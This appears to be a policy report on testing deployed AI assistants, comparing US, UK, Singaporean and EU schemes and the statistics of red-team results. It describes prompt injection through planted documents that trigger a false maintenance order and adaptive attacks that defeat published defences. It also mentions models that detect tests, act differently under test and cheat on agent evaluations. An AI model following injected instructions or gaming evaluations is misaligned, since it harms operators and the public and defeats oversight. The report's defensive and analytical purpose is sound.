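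The study should measure whether testers can still exploit a serious weakness, because breaches are too rare to compare without a very large sample. To detect a fall in serious incidents from 4 to 2 per cent of organisations a year, CISA would need about 1,140 organisations in each half of the study, by the same statistical standards as for repeated attacks on a model. About 95 in each half would be enough to detect a fall from 60 to 40 per cent in the share with an exploitable weakness. CISA would test one half in the first year and both halves in the second, which comes to 95 tests and then 190. At ten working days each, these tests would occupy nearly six teams for two years. Only the 95 repeat tests would be extra work, because every organisation was going to get one test anyway.

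At organisations with an AI assistant, the testers could add standard checks, counting the rights that the assistant's account doesn't need and recording how often a planted document makes it take a forbidden action. Perhaps only 20 or 30 of the 190 would have such a system, too few to measure precisely how CISA's help affects AI security. CISA could still publish the totals, which would give operators their first figures on how installed assistants perform under attack.

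Scanning needs a different design because it is open to everyone, and CISA would have no reason to make anybody wait. CISA could choose small utilities at random from those that haven't signed up and have a regional adviser call them. It would then compare all the utilities that got a call with all those that didn't, whether or not they signed up, so self-selection could not distort the comparison. Six months later, CISA could check from outside how many vulnerable systems each group had exposed to the internet. It would also learn whether a phone call is enough to get utilities that have never asked for help to sign up.

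If only one in five of the utilities called signed up, the average effect across all those called would be a fifth of the effect on those that signed up, and the study would need about 25 times as many utilities as one in which every utility took part. There are 50,000 small water utilities, so CISA could find enough for the study if it still had the advisers to make the calls.

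## How do governments outside the United States do this?

The United Kingdom, Singapore and the European Union all have ways of testing AI, but none seems to match CISA's offer of free testing by government staff for almost any organisation that asks. British government testers work mainly on models, while operators hire private companies to test the systems they run. Singapore introduces operators to private testers. The European Commission can demand access to a model and fine the company that provides it.

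### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It says that it has £66 million a year in funding and that it tests leading AI systems both before and after launch. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a republished New York Times report, describes how AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team passes its findings to the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

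The institute has no regulatory power, so it cannot require developers to fix flaws. Developers don't tell it how they train their top models, and it shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in January 2026 a member of Parliament asked which developers had given the institute early access to their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on such tests, for commercial and security reasons, although the institute publishes results where it can. A British water company therefore can't count on finding out whether anyone has tested the model in its AI assistant.

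UK AISI has tested at least one complete application, GOV.UK Chat, for the organisation that runs it. The chatbot uses one of Anthropic's Claude models to answer the public's questions from official guidance. The Government Digital Service tried it with up to 2,000 users over four weeks in 2025. According to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, a public record from October 2025, the team assessed the chatbot for jailbreaks with UK AISI and tested for them again in its IT Health Check, the British government's term for a security test of an IT system. The chatbot was resilient overall in both exercises, but the testers warned that nobody could guarantee it would resist every attempt.

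The chatbot's developers also consulted UK AISI about two sets of guardrails. One blocks inappropriate questions before the model answers, and the other checks each answer before the user sees it. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) announced in May that all users of the GOV.UK app would get access to the chatbot.

This was a deployment-level test because it covered the operator's own instructions, documents and filters. The published accounts don't give the number of attacks or how many succeeded, so another operator can't use them to judge how strong the guardrails are. GOV.UK Chat is easier to protect than the water utility's assistant. It draws only on published government guidance, so it has nothing like the contractors' upload folder. It also can't take actions for a user, so a successful attack might produce a wrong or offensive answer but not a maintenance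 order.

The Government Digital Service belongs to the same department as UK AISI. A hospital or water company has no obvious way to ask for a similar test.

### Private testers and free advice in Britain

*CHECK penetration testing* describes a scheme in which companies assured by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) test the systems of public bodies and critical national infrastructure. The organisation that wants the test hires one of these companies. NCSC assesses the testers' technical competence, their use of its testing method and their continuing training, and makes basic checks on each company's finances and security.

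*A buyer's guide to CHECK in 2025* (Cradduck, 2025) explains that CHECK tests are mandatory for public-sector systems with classified data and open to any other organisation. Cradduck wrote the guide for Pen Test Partners, a security testing company with an interest in promoting the scheme. NCSC reviews the test reports and uses anonymised findings to identify national risks, so it learns about common weaknesses without employing all the testers. Since 2025 each team leader has needed a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council, but a title in security testing does not show experience of attacking language models.

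The NCSC's free help is mostly guidance and warnings. WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* lists the NCSC's advice, training and Early Warning service. The letter recommends the same precautions against attackers who use AI as against any others. These precautions could protect the network around the assistant, but they don't test the assistant itself.

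The UK government has also run weekly events at which staff, working with specialists from UK AISI and NCSC, used advanced AI models to scan public code from across government for weaknesses. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan said in October 2026 that AI had helped identify and address more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in two government pilots. He added that the government's central monitoring service had cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. These figures concern testing with AI. They could include a fault in the software around a government chatbot, but they don't measure how well any department's chatbot withstands manipulation.

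The UK government will consider strengthening its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect services such as hospitals and utilities from emerging risks, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. This could place stricter duties on the operators of these services, but the government has not said whether it would include compulsory tests of their AI systems.

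### Which government tests first?

UK AISI relies on American companies for most of the models it tests. In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their newest models until US agencies had tested them, Politico reported. A senior US official, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, said the administration wanted to make American systems secure before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

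It is unclear how much testing the request prevented. Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, although five months earlier the institute had been the only non-American government body with access to the original Mythos. Anthropic said the new model was available only to a set of US organisations. Both the request and wider American restrictions may have influenced its decision, because the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

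On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) also reported the news, with no immediate comment from the US administration or the two companies. The next day Narayan, now in the cabinet, announced that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all of them, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. When Bloomberg asked how long the access would last, Narayan replied that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

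The case for the United States testing first is strongest for models that are good at breaking into networks. A model is easier to steal or misuse when more people have access to it, and a US review gives American defenders time to find and repair weaknesses that the model could exploit. But if the review takes most of the time before release, the British testers may have only a few days to find faults that the Americans missed. The two institutes examined different parts of ChatGPT Agent and found different problems, so a second team is useful.

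The delay would matter most to a British operator if a developer sold a model in the UK before UK AISI had examined it. This did not happen with Mythos 5.1, because British organisations couldn't use it. If the model had been on general sale, UK AISI could have tested it as an ordinary customer, but probably without the unreleased safeguards and unfiltered versions that a developer can provide.

### Singapore's pilot and its successor

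Singapore's scheme is much closer to a test of the utility's own assistant. In February 2025 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the regulator for telecommunications and media, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It paired 17 organisations using generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places and represented ten industries, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*.

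The AI Verify Foundation required each application to be live or intended to go live. An outside firm had to test the whole application, not just the model. Most of the testing took place in March and April 2025. The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* records that 15 applications summarised text and 13 answered questions using retrieved documents, as the utility's assistant does. Many did more than one of these jobs. Twelve applications served an organisation's own staff, and 12 kept a person involved in the process.

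The participants found it difficult to decide what to test. Most were interested in the risks of inaccurate or unreliable answers, breaches of rules that applied to their particular use, and harmful content. They rarely used standard sets of test questions, because these didn't fit their applications. Most wrote their own, and many added adversarial red teaming or simulations of unusual cases. People and language models were the most common judges of the answers, but according to the pilot's report, a language model needs careful checking against human judgement before it is used this way.

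The report also recommends examining an application's intermediate steps as well as its final answer, as the testers did in the water utility example. These recommendations are based on practitioners' experience, and the pilot did not measure whether the applications became safer. One of the pilot's aims was to help build a market for outside testing, so neither the organisers nor the testing firms were neutral about its value.

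The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened on 7 July 2025. The AI Verify Foundation assesses each application and introduces the operator to testers, and the operator then chooses one through commercial discussions. The operator and tester have three months to complete the test and write a case study for publication. Despite its name, the sandbox does not supply a separate software environment for tests.

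IMDA and the foundation do not carry out the tests, and they see the results only if the operator or tester asks to share them and they agree. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, a guide for applicants, the case study covers the application, the methods and the difficulties, but need not include the results. Regulators may observe if the participant is willing, and nobody certifies the application at the end. The foundation's introductions are free, but the tester may charge a fee. When the guide came out, IMDA and the foundation were still working on a partial subsidy, which would require testing in Singapore, among other conditions.

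By May 2026 the scheme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation (2026). That total probably includes the pilot, since its 17 applications and the latest 13 add up to 30. Guardrails AI recently tested a chatbot that junior doctors at Changi General Hospital use to look up guidelines on diagnosis, treatment and drug doses. A wrong dose from the chatbot could harm a patient even without an attack. Another firm tested an accounting application with autonomous AI agents.

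An application must add something new to what IMDA and the foundation already know. This suits a programme that aims to develop methods, but it limits the scheme as a public service. If one water utility had already tested an AI assistant, a second utility using the same product could have trouble getting in, even if it had given the assistant far more dangerous permissions.

The pilot's participants asked for a way to accredit testers, and in May 2026 Singapore announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which will recognise independent firms that can show they are competent to test AI. Singapore could then have a scheme like Britain's CHECK, but for AI. It would help operators that can afford a tester but don't know how to choose one.

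### The European Union's power to demand access

Of these arrangements, only the EU's AI Act lets a government force a company to submit a model for testing. It covers providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task and be built into other companies' products. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these providers on 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

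Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test their own models if these pose "systemic risk", meaning they are among the most capable and their failures could have large effects across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the provider can dispute this. The provider must evaluate the model by recognised methods, including documented adversarial testing, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and tampering.

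The Commission can ask the provider for documents and information under Article 91. If these are not enough to show whether the provider is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's independent scientific panel. It can appoint outside experts and request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.

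Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that ignores them or refuses access. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

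The Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92, but its AI Office, which supervises these providers, has some experience of testing. The European Commission reported that the office and two other members of an international network of government institutes ran cybersecurity tests on AI agents in a joint exercise, with results published in July 2025. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) also describes the exercise, which aimed to develop better shared ways of testing agents. Participants joined voluntarily and did not examine any operator's installation, so the exercise offers little guidance on how a compulsory evaluation would go.

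A European water utility can't order an evaluation under Article 92. The company that sold it the assistant can at least complain to the AI Office about the model's provider, because Article 89 gives that right to businesses that build products on someone else's model. The utility could report a weakness to its vendor and urge the vendor to complain. Even then, the Commission would be evaluating the model and would have no reason to look at the assistant's supervisor rights.

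Another EU law, the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, covers the utility's network. It lets national authorities subject the larger operators of essential services, including drinking water, to security audits and scans, and order them to carry out an audit's recommendations by a deadline. When an independent body carries out a targeted audit, the operator normally pays for it. An auditor could examine an AI assistant as part of the network, but the directive does not require a test for prompt injection.

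The same directive has the closest equivalent to CISA's free scanning. It requires national incident response teams to scan a covered organisation's systems for serious vulnerabilities if the organisation asks. The directive generally excludes organisations with fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover below €10 million, so a utility with 12 employees would usually not be covered.

The AI Act's public testing support is mainly for companies developing AI. Article 57 provides for regulatory sandboxes, where developers can test a system under an authority's supervision before it goes into use. The EU also helps fund facilities where companies can try out AI for healthcare, manufacturing, farming and cities. Either could help the assistant's vendor improve its product, but neither is meant for checking an assistant that a utility has already connected to its own documents and work orders.

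### Gains and losses compared with help on request

| Arrangement | Who is tested | Who pays | Is it voluntary? | Who sees the result | Can a repair be required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Mainly model developers | The government | Yes | The developer and parts of government, with some results published | No |
| CHECK (UK) | Public bodies and infrastructure operators | The organisation that orders the test | Yes, except for public-sector systems with classified data | The organisation, its testers and NCSC | Not by the scheme itself |
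| Global AI Assurance Sandbox (Singapore) | Organisations that build or run generative AI applications | The operator or the tester, possibly with a subsidy | Yes | The operator and the tester | No |
| AI Act evaluation (EU) | Providers of general-purpose models | The Commission | No | The Commission and the provider | Yes, with fines |

UK AISI can help far more operators than a team that visits one organisation at a time. It also gets more information from developers than CISA's testers are likely to see when examining a single utility. But its early access to models depends partly on decisions in Washington, and its tests rarely cover what an operator has connected to the model.

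CHECK avoids a government queue because more companies can join the scheme as demand grows. But operators have to pay for the tests, so a small water company may go without, while a large one can book a test whenever it needs one. CISA's tests are scarce, but they are free for the small utilities that get them.

Singapore gives operators access to AI testing specialists and has published more about tests of real installations than CISA has. But its government learns less from each test than CISA does, because it normally doesn't see the results. The scheme is also far too small to serve a whole sector, with about 30 applications in 15 months. Most participants cared more about accuracy than about attackers.

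Unlike CISA, the EU can act against a developer that refuses to cooperate or leaves a dangerous fault in place. But compulsion may make developers less open. OpenAI volunteered unreleased prototypes to UK AISI, whereas a company facing a fine might give the Commission only what the law requires. Nobody can judge this properly until the Commission has done some evaluations.

A CHECK company or one of Singapore's testers could find the whole route to the false maintenance order if the operator asked for a test and the vendor agreed. UK AISI or the Commission would normally examine only the model's part in that route.

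## What can a test result establish about real-world safety?

A successful attack proves that the tested version of a system had a weakness, but no number of failed attacks can prove that it had none. CSET made this point about red teaming, adding that people often treat the results as a guarantee, though they describe a system only at one time and under particular conditions.

The water utility's testers needed only one false maintenance order to prove that a contractor's report could trigger one. If they had seen none, what they could conclude would have depended on how many attacks they tried, how they chose them, and how closely the tested assistant matched the one in use.

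### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose the testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, *p*, the probability that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This is about 5 per cent when *p* is 1 per cent, and less for any larger *p*. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the result therefore rules out success rates above about 1 per cent. If all *n* attempts fail, the upper bound at this level is roughly 3/*n*.

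An attack that succeeds 1 per cent of the time can still be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

| Failed attempts, with no successes | Highest success rate the result allows | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | Nearly 100% |
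| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

The last column gives worst cases, and the true risk may be far lower or even zero. But the testers would need about 5,800 failures in a row to bring the worst case below 5 per cent.

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that no prompt injection had succeeded against its Claude Opus 5 model in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the upper bound on the success rate is 2.3 per cent. At that rate, an attacker would have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1 per cent success rate in an earlier test against an adaptive adversary, and describes that rate as a meaningful risk and the problem as unsolved.

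The 3/*n* rule works only if the attempts are independent. Testers who write 10 hostile reports and run each one 30 times make 300 attempts but test only 10 reports. If a given report nearly always works or nearly always fails, the 300 runs provide little more information than 10 would, and the upper bound is then 26 per cent. The utility should therefore ask for the number of different attacks as well as the number of runs.

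### Repeated attempts in practice

Success rates rise when attackers can try again, though more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a Gray Swan benchmark in which a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 worked 4.7 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 33.6 per cent with 10 attempts and 63 per cent with 100. The formula, which assumes independent attempts with equal chances, predicts about 38 and 99 per cent. In NIST's hijacking tests, the success rate also rose much less over 25 attempts than the formula predicts.

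Extra attempts probably achieve less because the scenarios differ in difficulty. In some, an attack succeeds within a few attempts, while in others nearly every attempt fails, so mostly hard scenarios remain after the first few attempts. A utility's own installation may be one of the easy ones, and the utility can't find out from an average over other people's scenarios.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes a way to predict the effect of many attempts from a small test. Testers try each harmful request a few times, then fit a Beta distribution, a curve whose shape is set by two parameters, α and β, to the spread of success rates across the requests. From this curve they calculate the share of requests that would get past the model at least once in *N* attempts. When *N* is large, the share that would fail every time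 shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*⁻ᵅ. If α is 0.5, for example, making 100 times as many attempts cuts that share to about a tenth of its previous size.

The ranking of two attacks can also reverse as attempts accumulate. Suppose one attack always works on 30 per cent of requests and never on the rest, while another has a 10 per cent chance on every request. The first is three times as successful on a single attempt. By the fourth attempt, the second has overtaken it, with a cumulative success rate of 34 per cent that keeps rising towards 100. A utility that compared products on single attempts could therefore pick the wrong one. The method deals with jailbreaks, so somebody would have to check that it also works for planted documents. It also can't predict the effect of types of attack left out of the test.

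### Attackers who adapt

Even a correct upper bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. Suppose one wording in a million gets past the assistant, and works every time. Testers who pick 300 wordings at random have a 99.97 per cent chance of missing it. Their bound of 1 per cent is true of wordings picked at random, but an attacker who finds the working one will succeed the first time they use it.

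The early competition held by UK AISI and its partners shows how much the success rate depends on which attacks are selected. Only about 3 per cent of the attacks succeeded, but the organisers then used the data to build a benchmark on which attacks succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time against every agent tested, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. A real attacker can likewise keep only the attacks that work.

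In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The researchers suspected that the developers' tests had relied on fixed lists of old attacks or on automated attacks that used little computing power.

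The researchers tested the defences with four adaptive methods. Each method proposes candidate attacks, scores the results and uses the most promising ones to produce the next round. One uses the model's internal numbers, one trains a second language model to write better attacks, and one repeatedly alters earlier attempts. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 participants. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

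Two of the defences change the input text so that the model concentrates on the user's request. Old attacks got past them as little as 1 per cent of the time, but the adaptive search did so more than 95 per cent of the time. The search also got past three of four detection filters more than 90 per cent of the time and the fourth 71 per cent of the time. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, it succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. An operator that relies entirely on automated testing could therefore miss attacks that people would find.

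These figures don't predict how often an attack on the utility would work. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in the filter tests, let them see how strongly the filter rated each attempt as an attack. They still thought filters were worth having, because filters stop some unsophisticated attacks. A dishonest contractor would get much less feedback from the utility's system. But an attacker might buy the same assistant, or download the model if its developer has published it, and practise in private. The utility's logs would then show only one attempt, even if the attacker had already made thousands elsewhere.

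For this reason, the utility should give its testers the details of its defences and time to work around them. Nasr and colleagues argue that testing can never prove a defence robust and can show only that testers tried hard to break it and failed.

Ordinary software controls, such as the narrower permissions on the assistant's account, can support a stronger conclusion. An engineer can read the rule, check that every request passes through it, and send a few direct requests to confirm that it works. The conclusion then covers attacks that nobody tried, as long as the rule stays in place and the software has no flaw that lets someone bypass it.

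### Scope and testing time

Results for the same model can vary greatly with the setting, so a buyer who sees only one result could underestimate the risk. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported in February 2026, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

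Safeguards alone can cut an attacker's measured success rate by more than two-thirds. VentureBeat reported that in coding tests of the later Opus 4.8, an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03 per cent of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09 per cent with them. A percentage is therefore of little use to the utility unless it also knows the setting, the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on.

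Testers also have limited time. Suppose a weakness takes a skilled person 20 working days to find on average, with the same chance of success each day. A team that spends 10 days looking will miss it with probability e^(−10/20), or about 61 per cent. An attacker who works for 60 days has about a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Real searches are less regular, but an attacker can choose when to stop, while testers have a fixed schedule and the rest of the network to examine.

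The utility could estimate how many weaknesses the testers missed by using two teams that don't share notes. Suppose one team finds eight weaknesses, the other finds six, and four appear on both lists. A method similar to the one biologists use to count fish in a lake gives an estimated total of 8 × 6 ÷ 4, or 12. The teams have found 10 between them, so about two remain. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the easiest weaknesses and overlook the same difficult ones. A cheaper check is to plant a known weakness on the test copy and see whether the testers report it.

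### Test conditions and real conditions

A copy of the assistant may lack the live system's staff, alarms or documents, which the utility's testers had to take into account. Tests of models have a different problem because developers often give the government's testers models with reduced or removed safeguards, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. This is a sensible way to measure a model's capabilities, but the results may overstate how readily the public product would help an attacker. They could also understate the danger at the utility, where the model has access to an account that the government's testers never saw.

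Some models have also detected that they were being tested. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a reason to suspect that models behave differently in tests and in real use. The utility's test could contain obvious clues, such as an empty work queue, a valve number that doesn't exist and 50 contractors' reports uploaded on the same morning. A model that noticed them might be unusually careful, making the assistant look more secure than it is. It could also be less careful if it treated the exercise as a simulation in which nobody could get hurt.

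Evidence that a model can recognise a test doesn't establish how much its behaviour changes, or whether it changes in tests like the utility's. The testers could run the same attack in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one that resembles an ordinary working day. If the success rates differ, they should give more weight to the realistic version. They can't be sure they have removed every sign of a test from it, so they should also compare the results with the assistant's behaviour recorded in the live system's logs.

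Models sometimes get a good score without doing the task properly. CAISI has published an account of how models can cheat on AI agent evaluations, including lessons from using AI tools to search transcripts for cheating. Testers at the utility should also read what the assistant did in a sample of runs. They might find that the attack failed only because the file converter had crashed.

### When a result expires

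A vendor can replace the model the day after the test ends, and the replacement may be easier or harder to attack. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures from Anthropic showing that, within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 5.5 per cent of cases against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0 per cent against its successor, Opus 5. The corresponding rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were 20.8 and 20.0 per cent, and the other GPT-5.6 variants were less robust than Sol. A vendor that switched from GPT-5.5 to one of those variants to save money might make the utility's assistant easier to attack.

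An update can also improve a model on most safety measures and make it worse on a few. When Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6, the newer model did better on most measures of alignment, including resistance to misuse. But it was slightly more susceptible to harmful standing instructions and to "prefill", in which someone writes the beginning of the model's answer for it. An operator whose security depended on resistance to either one would not see the change in an overall score.

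There is no agreed rule about when to test again. The experts whose views Rao and colleagues collected asked whether the timing should depend on events, the calendar or both, and complained that outside evaluations are often "one-off events". The utility has agreed to repeat tests after changes to the model, the document sources or the permissions. The list below adds other events that could make an old result unreliable.

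| Event | What the testers should repeat |
|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model or moves to a cheaper variant | The planted-document attacks, with the same number of runs, and the ordinary questions |
| The vendor changes the assistant's standing instructions or filters | Attacks on the model, including new ones designed for the change |
| Someone connects a new document source or tool | Access checks, and attacks through the new route |
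| The assistant gets a new permission | Direct requests to the software, and the rating of possible harm |
| Researchers publish a new type of attack, or a similar product suffers an incident | That attack, adapted to the utility's installation |
| The logs show an order that nobody can explain | Tests of the route that the order took, once the incident team has finished |
| Approvers' workload or instructions change | The exercise in which staff review false drafts |
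| A year passes without any of these events | A short version of the whole test |

The utility may not hear about every update. It can ask for notice of updates in its contract and run a short weekly check, using the same ordinary questions and one harmless planted instruction each time. A sudden change in the answers would be a reason to call the vendor.

### A secure system can be unsafe

Suppose the testers make 300 attempts to manipulate the assistant and all of them fail. The next day, an operator asks how much hypochlorite solution to add to a one-million-litre tank of water to reach 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre. This takes 2 kilograms of chlorine, or 16 litres of the utility's current solution, which contains 125 grams per litre. But the assistant relies on an old manual for a solution of 50 grams per litre and recommends 40 litres. If the operator followed this advice, the tank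 would receive 5 kilograms of chlorine, two and a half times the intended dose.

The assistant made the error without being attacked, so an attack test would probably have missed it. Finding it requires dosing questions with known answers, written by someone who understands water treatment.

Suppose another office uses an AI system to sort incoming letters. The system can only choose one of six departments for each letter, and a clerk checks the results every afternoon. Hidden text in a letter makes the system choose the wrong department in eight runs out of 10. The system is badly insecure, but because its permissions are so limited, the worst an attacker can do through it is delay a letter by a few hours.

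The second system would become dangerous if somebody gave it new powers or stopped checking its work. If the office used it to pick out urgent reports of contaminated water, a delay of a few hours could make people ill. Its safety depends on how people use it, which the attack success rate doesn't measure.

A rough formula shows what an attack test leaves out. The expected number of harmful events in a year is

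*A* × *s* × *u* + *N* × *e* × *m*

where *A* is the number of attacks, *s* the chance that an attack succeeds and *u* the chance that nobody stops its effects in time. In the second part, *N* is the number of ordinary uses, *e* the chance of a dangerous error without an attack and *m* the chance that staff miss it. An attack test mainly provides an estimate of *s*.

Suppose the utility faces two attacks a year, with *s* at 30 per cent and *u* at 10 per cent. Attacks would then cause an expected 0.06 harmful events a year. Suppose also that staff ask 2,000 dosing questions a year, 0.5 per cent of the answers are dangerously wrong, and staff miss one in 10 of those errors. Ordinary mistakes would then cause an expected one harmful event a year. In this invented case, perfect security would prevent only about 6 per cent of harmful events. The balance could easily be different elsewhere, especially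 since attackers can aim for the most harmful outcome.

### Evidence from everyday use

The utility has to observe the assistant at work to estimate the rest of the formula. CAISI called monitoring after deployment "a crucial practice" when it announced the NIST report. In the report, Rao and colleagues drew on workshops and a literature review to identify six things to monitor: whether the system still works as intended, whether its service is reliable, how people interact with it, its security, its compliance with rules, and its wider effects on society. The report mainly documents experts' views and unsolved problems, and it doesn't show that any particular method makes a system safer.

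The utility's most urgent task is to check the assistant's answers. A water engineer could review a random sample of dosing answers each month against the current manual. Rao and colleagues found that such checks are difficult in many fields because reliable correct answers are scarce, and people may have to produce them by hand or wait a long time for them. Dosing is easier to check than most subjects because the engineer can calculate the answer. The workshop participants saw a need for thresholds that trigger a review, so the utility also needs to decide in advance how many errors would make it stop using the assistant for dosing.

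Logs can be hard to use when the question is on the vendor's servers, the retrieved document is at the utility, and the resulting order is in a third company's software. Rao and colleagues list scattered logs and the risk of exposing private information as barriers to monitoring. The utility and its vendor could give each question a reference number that all three systems record, which would link the logs without copying employees' names into every one.

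Incident reports can reveal problems that no tester imagined. But an absence of reports is weak evidence of safety, because people have to notice a problem and then report it. If only a share *d* of dangerous errors leads to a report, *n* uses without a report give an upper bound of about 3/(*nd*) on the error rate. If staff report every dangerous error, 1,000 dosing answers without a report give a bound of 0.3 per cent. If they report only one in 10, the bound is 3 per cent, so there could have been 30 unreported dangerous answers.

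Better reporting within one utility would not be enough for rare problems, which may occur only once or twice in a whole sector. Rao and colleagues describe a lack of shared definitions, unclear reporting channels and weak incentives to report. Existing public databases use different criteria and depend heavily on news coverage. A wrong chlorine dose that an operator caught in time would probably never appear in the news, though other utilities could learn from it.

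The utility also needs to know how its staff rely on the assistant. In one possible study, 40 operators each answer 20 dosing questions. Half the operators use only the manual, and the other half also have the assistant, which gives wrong answers to four of the questions. The researchers count how often each group arrives at a dangerous dose. They repeat the study after six months, because operators who have seen hundreds of correct answers may have stopped checking the assistant's work. The study should take place away from the real tanks, and the researchers should explain the wrong answers to the operators afterwards.

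Such work appears to be scarce. Rao and colleagues found that human factors came up in a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and suggested that researchers may have neglected the subject. The opposite was true of security. Participants also doubted that pop-up surveys would help, because most people ignore them and those who answer tend to be unhappy. Watching how staff use the assistant takes more time, but it also covers people who trust the assistant too much and would never think to complain.

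### The risk of false assurance

A good test result can make a system more dangerous if people respond by becoming less vigilant. Suppose that before the test, an attack on the assistant works 30 per cent of the time and staff catch 80 per cent of the resulting false orders. The chance that an attack gets past both the assistant and the staff is 6 per cent. Repairs then reduce the attack's success rate against the assistant to 10 per cent, but staff hear that the assistant has passed a government test and catch only 20 per cent of the false orders. The chance that an attack gets past both rises to 8 per cent.

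Managers may also treat the test as the achievement. Majumdar and colleagues warn that red teaming becomes "performative" unless an organisation tracks the problems found, fixes the important ones and checks that the fixes haven't caused new ones. A utility could file the report and reassure customers that its system was tested without fixing any of the weaknesses.

Doubts about who does the testing add to the problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI systems still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they choose. This overstates the case, since government institutes in the US and the UK have also tested models, but they have covered few complete installations, and many of their results are private.

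Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) contrasts car crash testing with CAISI's agreements with AI developers. For cars, a federal agency runs the tests, publishes the data and sets national standards. CAISI described its agreements as a way to share information and encourage "voluntary product improvements". The word "government" may still lead customers to imagine something like a crash test.

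Imperfect tests still find real flaws. The utility's false maintenance order would be dangerous even if its testers had missed 10 other flaws, and narrower permissions would reduce that danger. Tests can also reveal large differences between products, as NIST noted after the 2026 competition. In the results quoted by Schneier on Security, the most robust model from another developer had an attack success rate of 16.5 per cent within 15 attempts, more than eight times that of Opus 5. Those figures came from Anthropic and may not carry over to another setting, but a difference that large is worth investigating before a purchase.

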